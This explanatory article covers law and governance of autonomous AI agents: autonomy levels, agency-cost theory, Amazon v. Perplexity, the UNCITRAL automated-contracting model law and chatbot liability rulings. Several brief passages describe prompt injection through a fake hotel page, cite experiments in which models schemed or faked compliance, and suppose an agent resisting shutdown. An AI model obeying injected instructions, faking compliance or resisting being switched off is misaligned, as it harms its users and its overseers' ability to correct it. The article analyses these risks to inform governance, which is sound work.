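# Governing autonomous AI agents: the right to act, responsibility, security and economics

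## What an AI agent is and the four questions it raises

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps toward a goal, using software tools, with limited human direction. It can log in to accounts, change files, send messages and spend money. Computer scientists have long used "agent" for any program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, but today the word mostly means a system built around a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text and code. Governing agents raises four questions: who may let an agent act, who is responsible for what it does, how to protect it from manipulation, and who pays for and profits from its activity.

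### How an agent works

Suppose a user in Leeds tells an agent to book four days in Lisbon in May, flight and hotel, for under £900. The software around the language model, which engineers call scaffolding, gives the model this goal and a list of tools: a flight search, a web browser, a calendar and a saved payment card. The model generates a plan and then requests a first tool call, such as a flight search for certain dates. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the text the model works from. The model then generates the next step: a search for other dates if the fares are too high, or a hotel search if the flight fits. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or some limit stops it. Most agents also have a memory, a store of earlier results and preferences that the model can consult.

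The model only produces text. The scaffolding turns that text into actions such as purchases, so it is the natural place to set limits. If the payment card isn't on the agent's tool list, no plan can end in a charge to it. The loop also has a weakness, because a hotel's web page enters the same stream of text as the user's request. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them.

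A chatbot asked about the same trip only produces an itinerary. The user still has to open the airline's site, check the fare and pay, and each step is a chance to notice that the dates are wrong. An agent removes those chances unless somebody adds approval points, where it must stop until a human agrees.

Older automation, such as trading bots and scheduled scripts, has acted for decades without a person triggering each action. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) points out that an observer could mostly list in advance what such a program might do. Nobody can write that list for an agent that picks its own tools and intermediate steps, so a rule that lists approved actions one by one will always have gaps.

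### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ widely in how much they do alone. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, set out a five-level scale of autonomy in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026).

| Level | What the system does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to one request, with no initiative or outside action | Summarises a document |
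| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes them; the user carries them out | Checks a calendar and suggests meeting times |
| Operator | Handles a bounded task from start to finish once authorized | Submits an expense claim |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work unprompted; needs approval for high-impact decisions | Would spot a conference in the calendar, arrange the travel and ask before paying |
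| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Would run a small online shop on its own budget |

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and called the top two levels largely theoretical. That may already be out of date. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the September launch announcement for a consumer agent, advertised a system that "proactively helps people meet their goals", and acting unprompted is part of what defines a collaborator. However, the announcement is marketing, so it is weak evidence of what the product does.

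The scale also doesn't distinguish ability from permission. An operator may be more skilled than an assistant, or it may just have more permission to act.

### The parties and their permissions

Five parties can have a stake in the Lisbon booking. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer, which here might be an online travel company, uses the agent in its own business or offers it to customers. The user gives the instruction. The platform, such as the airline, owns a website or service on which the agent acts. The outsider is someone harmed without having agreed to anything, such as a travelling companion whose passport scan the agent sends to the wrong address. One company can fill several of these roles, as Meta does with Muse. Companies can also share a role. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* warns that accountability becomes diffuse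 across model providers, orchestration platforms, extension developers, businesses and end users unless someone defines their responsibilities.

Authorization is permission for an agent to take a given kind of action, and it nearly always covers less than the agent is technically able to do. An agent with the user's card and airline login can buy any seat on any flight, even if the user has authorized only one return ticket to Lisbon within the budget. The problem is much older than software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people who hold power on behalf of others can always use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. A designer can narrow the gap by giving the agent only the access its present task needs, a practice known as least privilege. In this example, a prepaid card with £900 on it would limit the agent's spending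 more effectively than a paragraph of instructions.

### Four questions about one trip

Who may let the agent act? The user has agreed to something, but the instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may accept a non-refundable fare, agree to the airline's terms or share a passport number. Human agents also get incomplete instructions. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law, they must reasonably infer what the person they act for wants, and sometimes must ask. Kolt expects AI agents to need similar rules for interpreting instructions. The airline also has a say, since it may object to automated visitors on its site.

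Suppose the agent books a nonrefundable flight for March when the user asked for May. The developer's model misread the date, the travel company had removed the confirmation screen to make booking faster, and the airline sold the seat in good faith. Who is responsible depends first on attribution, the legal rule that treats an agent's act as the act of a particular person or company. In *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written for a general audience, Kolt separates the contract question of whether the agent's act binds the user from the tort question of how users, developers and intermediaries share liability for harm. The answers can differ, since a user might be bound to pay the airline and still have a claim against the travel company.

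A third kind of problem is manipulation by outsiders. A fake hotel page could contain hidden instructions for the agent to send a deposit to a stranger's account. An approval point before each payment would probably catch that, but one before every step would hand the whole job back to the user. Somebody therefore has to decide how much convenience to give up for protection.

The remaining question is about money. The user pays for the trip, but someone also pays for the computing, and the developer wants a return. Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of the purchases made through it. Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than the company's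 apps. A commission on hotel bookings would give a developer a reason to prefer some hotels to others, and the user in Leeds would have a hard time noticing.

### The economic theory of agency

Economists studied this situation in people long before AI agents existed. A principal hands a task to an agent who has more time or skill. The agent knows more than the principal about their own competence before being hired and about the quality of their work afterward. The principal can monitor the agent, but complete monitoring costs too much or requires the expertise the principal hired the agent for. In economics, agency costs are the losses that follow when the two parties' aims diverge, plus the expense of keeping those aims aligned.

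Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applied this theory to AI agents in a January 2025 preprint. The final text, Kolt (2026), appeared in the *Notre Dame Law Review* in August 2026. He uses the law of agency only as a framework for analysis. Under the *Restatement*, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The information gap still exists, because the user in Leeds sees a booking for £870 but not the better flight that the agent passed over.

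According to Kolt, most traditional remedies do not carry over to AI agents. Employers use commissions and share options to tie an agent's income to their own, but a language model has no income to protect. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Prison, fines and disgrace likewise deter people who value their freedom, savings and reputation. A developer could try to build such concerns into an agent, but Kolt argues that this would backfire, because an agent that valued its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Dismissal still works, because a principal can revoke an agent's access, though this is very costly for a business that has come to depend on the agent.

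Kolt adds that incentives often target the wrong problem. They work on motivation, which is the problem when a chief executive enriches himself at shareholders' expense. But a customer-service agent that gives wrong information about an unfamiliar case lacks competence, which a bonus won't fix. This part of the argument could weaken if more evidence emerges that AI agents act in their own interest. Kolt calls the current evidence limited "though growing", and cites experiments in which models schemed or faked compliance.

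The monitoring used for human employees carries over to AI agents in part. Agents work too fast, and in too many copies, for people to check each step, and AI monitors share the flaws of the systems they check. But software can record everything it does, which no human employee can do.

Another question is whom the agent serves. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with developers, who have a persistent and mostly hidden influence over agents that nominally work for someone else. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has given it instructions, hidden from the user, to favor retailers that share revenue.

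*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defends two of the old remedies: designing incentive schemes for the agents and constraining which outcomes are possible. The case for constraints is stronger, because a spending cap, for example, works whatever the agent is built to pursue. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, go further and hold that technical infrastructure already constrains AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents.

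Punishment also still works against the people and companies behind an agent, if somebody can find them. Shruti Rajagopalan uses history to make this point in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality, and each has acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that position.

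### The scale of use in late 2026

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates use, since a few weeks after the launch just over 3 million people prompted the agent at least once a week, according to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

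Tasks are also getting longer. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models' capabilities in work relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's method to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time (how long horizons take to double) changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

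Everyday work is messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies, using a stricter 80% success rate. He found that the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Even on the lower figures, a longer task usually means that an agent takes more steps between human checks.

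### Kinds of rules

Rules for agents vary in force. Binding law, such as a statute or an EU regulation, creates duties that authorities or injured parties can enforce. A court ruling decides one dispute and binds the parties to it, though in common-law countries it can also bind lower courts in later cases. Technical standards specify how systems connect or prove their identity. One example is the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for linking agents to tools. Adopting a standard is optional unless a law or contract requires it, but a product that doesn't follow it may not work with others. Voluntary guidance is official advice that carries no penalty of its own, but courts may use it to judge what care was reasonable. The DRCF paper has even less force because it states that it is not policy, although in it the four regulators affirm that existing UK law covers agents.

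These kinds can combine. In 2026 US senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require consumer agents to act under limited authorization that users can revoke, and to keep records of their actions. Another provision would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology the job of finding suitable technical standards that agents and platforms can use to verify each other's identity. The bill will have legal force only if Congress enacts it.

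## Amazon v. Perplexity: may a user's agent enter a website?

A user can give an agent the password to an online account, but the account is on someone else's computers, and their owner may object. The first US appeals court to consider whose permission counts when an AI agent is involved ruled in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. It found that Amazon probably couldn't use an anti-hacking law to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. The ruling is narrow, and Amazon has since turned to other methods.

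### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user logs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to buy printer paper. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on a certain product. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page, and the cycle repeats.

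Perplexity's servers therefore guide the shopping but never exchange data directly with Amazon's servers. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, attributes the outcome of the appeal to this detail. Perplexity's servers do receive screenshots, which can include past orders and delivery addresses when the agent is inside a password-protected account.

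### Why Amazon objected

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet. Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer, gave Amazon's version of it in the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store and asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

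Identification here means the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to state what kind of program it is. According to Kaba, Comet's string matched Google Chrome's. Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse a more honest string, because Amazon had made clear that such a string would let Amazon block the Assistant. The string is weak evidence of a program's identity, since any program can send any text. US standards bodies are working on better proof of an agent's identity.

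Kaba also objected on grounds of security and quality. The Assistant might miss the best price or delivery method, and it didn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. (Amazon also sells advertising aimed at human shoppers, which an agent may ignore.) Perplexity answered in a blog post, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), that large corporations were using legal threats to block innovation.

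### The anti-hacking law and the Facebook precedent

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA, which Congress passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It makes unauthorized access a crime and lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or by exceeding it, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. "Protected computer" covers practically any machine connected to the internet.

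Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures offered a service that worked through people's Facebook accounts, using login details they had volunteered. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and put up blocks, but Power Ventures carried on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have consented to it, and that access after such a letter is unauthorized. Perplexity likewise had users' consent, but Amazon had objected and put up a technical block.

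But later cases had narrowed the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of it, such as a folder or database. It also held that people who are allowed to see information don't violate the CFAA by obtaining it for an improper purpose.

### From injunction to reversal

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, she also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on its response, partly on staff time to build blocking tools.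 This reasoning matches *Power Ventures*, under which a third party needs permission from both the user and the platform. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it on March 16, a day before it was due to start.

On appeal, Perplexity argued that none of its computers had entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to autofill, which types a user's address into a form. Amazon replied that autofill doesn't take directions from a company's servers on where to go next. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

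The three judges, including Tung, ruled for Perplexity on August 4. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, which SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) summarizes. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They reasoned that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and so can't be the one who accesses Amazon. They did not need to decide whether software could ever have legal personality. They also found that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. They concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

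The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* instead of overruling it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the 2016 court had concentrated on authorization and assumed that Power Ventures itself had accessed Facebook. In the Perplexity case, the judges ruled on access and did not reach authorization. A platform in these states can therefore still override its users' consent under the CFAA if the outside company itself accesses the site.

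The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applied to Amazon's civil suit because the same words define both the civil violation and the crime. Under a broader reading, customers who gave Perplexity access could be criminally liable for helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant that.

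The judges also called Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and its evidence of cybersecurity risk limited, and they thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, describing the Assistant as "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

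### Contract law and the return to the lower court

The judges said they were not creating any "new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service for users. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), they also did not decide whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss, or whether a developer with a different degree of control over its agent would count as accessing a site. They were only predicting who would probably win, based on an early record.

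A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. In an earlier dispute, the Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ did not access LinkedIn "without authorization" by copying public profiles. Ropes & Gray points out that LinkedIn still won eventually. The lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case closed with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Amazon's terms most obviously bind its customers. To use them against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted them, or rely on a tort such as tortious interference, which covers inducing others to break their contracts.

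On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and alleging that server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told them. The August ruling depends on which servers exchanged data with each other, so evidence on that point could reopen the question of access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon is now relying on contract law.

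The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon told Muse users in a popup that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". It again complained that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had written at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon doesn't need a court order for a block like this, as long as it can recognize the agent.

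### When would "the user did it" fail?

The August ruling relied on two facts: the user asked for the task, and the user's browser made the contact with Amazon. The second fact can't be enough by itself. Criminals who run a botnet, a network of other people's infected computers, can make those machines log in to a bank. The criminals' own server never contacts the bank, yet nobody would conclude that the owners of the infected machines broke in. Comet differs because its users know about the Assistant and direct it. The argument therefore depends largely on the user's direction, and it should be weaker when users give less of it.

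Suppose a user tells a more autonomous agent in January to keep the house stocked with coffee, and every few weeks it logs in to Amazon from the user's laptop without another prompt. The CFAA requires intentional access, and it is a stretch to say the user intended a June visit they didn't know about. But it doesn't follow that the developer intended it. If the agent is a tool, and neither the user nor the developer intended the visit, perhaps nobody "accessed" Amazon in the statute's sense. On the court's logic, autonomy alone therefore seems more likely to leave nobody liable than to make the developer liable, although Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability when agents have greater autonomy.

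Closer control by the developer is a more serious threat to the argument. Perplexity's servers already direct the Assistant around the page, and the judges found that insufficient. The result would probably change if the browser ran in the developer's data center and logged in with a stored password, because the developer's machines would then contact Amazon directly. Some agents have worked this way, including OpenAI's Operator in 2025. The argument should also fail if a developer used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting prices for products the user never asked about. The traffic would still pass through the user's laptop, but the user wouldn't have directed it.

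A test that depends so much on where the browser runs is somewhat unsatisfying. Moving the browser from a laptop to a data center doesn't change what the user wants, and it mostly doesn't change what happens in Amazon's store. The law firm Wilson Sonsini already advises developers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents use, and a company can do this without giving those sites any more say over its agents. In the test's defense, the statute is about entry, and developers can check whether their servers will connect to a site before they launch a product.

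Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, expects less certainty than that. He writes that a software provider becomes the legally relevant actor when its help crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line". He compares two older cases. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers of a remote video-recording service made the copies, because they pressed the button. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster defeated RMG, which provided software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats. As Goldman understands it, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through internet addresses associated with it, to avoid blocks. He predicts inconsistent rulings and high defense costs.

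### The platform's case and the user's case

Amazon first argues that it should control its own property. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Security is another reason for wanting that control, because an agent that reads product pages inside a logged-in account could encounter a prompt injection there. Kaba cited 2025 reports that Comet was vulnerable to such attacks. The judges found Amazon's evidence thin, but others have also raised concerns about Comet. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported in late November on a suit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. That privacy allegation doesn't show that the Assistant harmed anyone on Amazon.

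The security argument is a better reason to make agents identify themselves than to ban them. If Amazon can recognize an agent, it can watch for suspicious orders and block the agents that cause trouble. Banning all agents needs a further justification, most obviously property rights.

Users also have a claim, because the account and its orders are theirs to manage, and using an agent to do so is arguably no different from using a password manager or autofill. Perplexity's appeal brief, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), warned that platforms could otherwise use criminal law to block competing technology that people choose to install. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, sees a pattern of big companies using the CFAA against newcomers. Journalists and researchers also study platforms with automated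 tools, which often depend on volunteers' accounts, and a brief described in Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) argued that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would deter them.

Both positions expose users to some risk. If Amazon is right that the Assistant's entry is unauthorized, a customer who turns it on may be helping to commit a federal crime. If Perplexity is right, the customer is the one who enters, and is therefore the natural target if the entry breaks Amazon's rules. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. Such claims look difficult after *Van Buren* as long as the user's own login remains valid, because using an account in a forbidden way differs from entering a forbidden part of the system. A breach of contract is much easier to show. Amazon seems more likely to suspend a user's account than to sue, but losing years of purchases and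 stored payment details could be enough to make a customer give up the agent.

### Rules that settle access in advance

European banking law handles a similar conflict differently. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a bank must let a regulated outside company view a customer's online payment account, or start a payment from it, if the customer consents. The company needs no contract with the bank, but it must identify itself. The bank may refuse access only for documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access. The directive doesn't cover shopping accounts, so it wouldn't have helped Comet. A similar rule for shopping accounts would have removed Perplexity's incentive to disguise its agent, because the company wouldn't have lost access by identifying itself.

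American proposals lean the same way. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) argues that the law should presume that an agent acting for a user has permission to enter. The Regulatory Review gives the full name of Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act as the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. If its provisions match that name, a platform could not turn away a user's agent merely because a competitor made it.

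## The UN model law on automated contracts

An agent with access to an online shop can place an order that somebody has to pay for. Contract law is based on two parties intending to bind themselves, but an agent may accept an offer whose terms no human on its side has seen. To address this, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model legislation for states to copy, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. No state appears to have enacted it yet, so these disputes are still decided under existing national contract law.

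### Intention without a human reader

Courts mostly infer intention from outward conduct. A shopper who clicks "buy" without reading the terms has normally agreed to them, whatever the shopper was thinking. Simple machines fit this approach well. The owner of a parking-ticket machine intends in advance to contract with anyone who puts in the right coins, and a company whose software reorders bolts when stock falls below 200 has chosen that rule.

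It is harder to tell what a party agreed to when an AI agent makes the contract. In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that AI systems pursue predefined objectives rather than simply performing predefined actions. A company that tells an agent to find a cheap supplier has intended the goal, but it may not have thought about the supplier the agent picks or the cancellation clause the agent accepts. If the deal turns out badly, the company could argue that it never agreed to it. The supplier could make the same argument if prices rise and it wants to get out.

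### What the model law provides

The model law covers any computer system that can act without a human having to review or intervene, including systems whose output nobody can predict exactly. It therefore covers AI agents, although UNCITRAL deliberately left the term "artificial intelligence" out of the text.

Under Article 5, on validity, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the system's actions. It may still refuse on other grounds, such as fraud or a consumer protection law that bans the clause in question.

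Article 7 lets the parties agree on their own procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they don't, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL lists factors that could identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. These factors can point to different people. In the Lisbon booking, the user wanted the trip, but the travel company deployed the agent and controlled its settings.

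Attribution doesn't settle liability. The model law also leaves aside any claim that the user may have against the company that supplies the agent.

Article 8 deals with unexpected actions and is optional, because some drafters thought that existing law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. Under the article, a party may not rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other didn't expect it. This applies unless the two had agreed otherwise.

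### An order for 10,000 units

Suppose a bicycle maker in Coventry tells its agent to buy 1,000 brake sets at £20 each, for a total of £20,000. The agent orders 10,000, for £200,000, and the supplier's sales software confirms the order within seconds.

Under Article 5, the bicycle maker can't get out of the contract just because nobody checked the order. Under Article 7, whether the order counts as the bicycle maker's depends first on what the two companies have agreed. If they have a framework contract under which an order above 2,000 units counts only if a manager confirms it, this order doesn't count, because no manager confirmed it. Without such an agreement, the order counts as the bicycle maker's because the bicycle maker was using the agent to buy parts.

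In a state that had enacted Article 8, the bicycle maker could try to disown the order. If the maker had bought about 1,000 sets every month for two years, the supplier should have known something was wrong. If the maker was a new customer and the supplier often sold 10,000 sets at a time, the supplier could probably rely on the order.

The condition about the bicycle maker's own expectations may be harder to meet. AI agents are known to make mistakes, so the supplier could argue that anyone who uses one should expect a wrong quantity now and then. If courts accepted this, Article 8 would rarely help anyone. UNCITRAL's guide supports a narrower reading, under which the court asks what the party could have expected of the particular action. The guide also records a view from the drafting that an action is unexpected if the party, had it known about the action, would have refused the contract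 or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. An order ten times too large seems to meet that test.

Article 8 also leaves open what happens to the 1,000 sets that the bicycle maker did want. According to UNCITRAL, a party can use the article to deny either that a contract exists or just that it contains a particular term. The bicycle maker might therefore dispute the quantity and keep the rest of the deal, but the article has no rule for replacing 10,000 with 1,000.

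### Adoption by late 2026

In a January 2025 status report, UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactment of the model law during 2024. Its overview of September 1, 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for the model law, which suggests that no state had reported an enactment by then. UNCITRAL relies on states for this information, so it could have missed one.

Two years is a short time for states to adopt a model law. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce had influenced legislation in 87 states by the start of 2025, after almost three decades. The Commonwealth may speed up adoption. Its 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade covers automated contracting, according to the law journal CILJ. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes it as a way to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

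Companies may not need to wait for legislation. At its July 2026 session, the Commission told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and others on model contract terms for automated contracting, as ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) reports. Two companies that trade regularly could use such terms to set order limits and decide who pays for an agent's mistakes, but the terms wouldn't help with a one-off purchase from a stranger.

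### The same order under common law

In England, the bicycle maker would probably plead mistake. A party that makes a mistake about the terms of a contract is normally still bound by it, unless the other side knew of the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant the same price per piece. The buyer must have realized the error, and the court refused to enforce the sale. On the same reasoning, the supplier couldn't accept an order it knew was a mistake.

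But the supplier's software confirmed the order before any employee saw it, so perhaps nobody knew of the mistake. English law is less clear about a party that should have known but didn't, while Article 8 expressly covers that situation. American law also tends to be better for the bicycle maker, since a court can set a contract aside if the other party had reason to know of a serious mistake.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. B2C2's trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's exchange. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known and believed from when he wrote the software until the trades. He hadn't expected anyone to trade at those prices by mistake, so the contracts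 stood.

That approach suits software that follows fixed rules, because the programmer chose the price in advance. It works less well for an agent built on a language model, whose developer never considered how many brake sets a bicycle maker in Coventry might need. The bicycle maker's instruction to the agent is better evidence of what the company intended. UNCITRAL considered including a rule on state of mind in the model law, but left the matter to judges.

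The supplier might instead rely on apparent authority, a doctrine that makes a company honor a deal its agent had no permission to make if the company led the other side to believe that the agent had permission. For example, a purchasing manager with a secret limit of £25,000 can commit an employer to a £200,000 purchase. Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, so a court would have to apply the doctrine by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since the bicycle maker gave its agent a purchasing account and paid for earlier orders. However, the supplier's belief must be reasonable, and a sudden tenfold increase should prompt a question. A signed mandate stating the agent's limit would let the supplier check whether an order is within it.

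If the bicycle maker lost the case, it might still owe much less than £200,000. If it keeps 1,000 sets and refuses the other 9,000, the supplier can normally claim the difference between the contract price and the market price on the refused sets. At a market price of £18, that comes to £18,000. The loss would be much larger for custom-made parts that nobody else wants.

### Chatbots that make promises

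The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to Air Canada's chatbot, customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

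Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

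Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, a tort, although the ruling is often cited as holding a company to its chatbot's promise. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defense, whereas taking care is usually no defense to a breach of contract. Treating the case as a tort rather than a breach of contract hardly affected the award, since the damages equaled the gap between the full fare and the bereavement fare.

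Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Both descriptions seem fair. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada neither explained its argument nor supplied the contract terms it relied on.

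A more recent Chinese case went the other way. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and the chatbot gave wrong information, then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The user sued the developer. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim in a ruling that Chinese media reported in January 2026. It held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration of its own and that the promise didn't express the developer's intention.

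The two results are compatible. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own fares, and a customer could reasonably believe the answers. The Chinese developer hadn't offered its chatbot as a way to negotiate compensation, and few people would expect a company to make such a promise through a chatbot. Article 7 would probably separate the cases in a similar way, because the outcome under it depends on who was using the system for the purpose in question.

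### Making the agent a legal person

All these rules attribute the software's actions to a human or a company. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools without legal personality, and the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's Assistant. The alternative is to make the agent a legal person, as a company is, so that it could own money, sign contracts and be sued.

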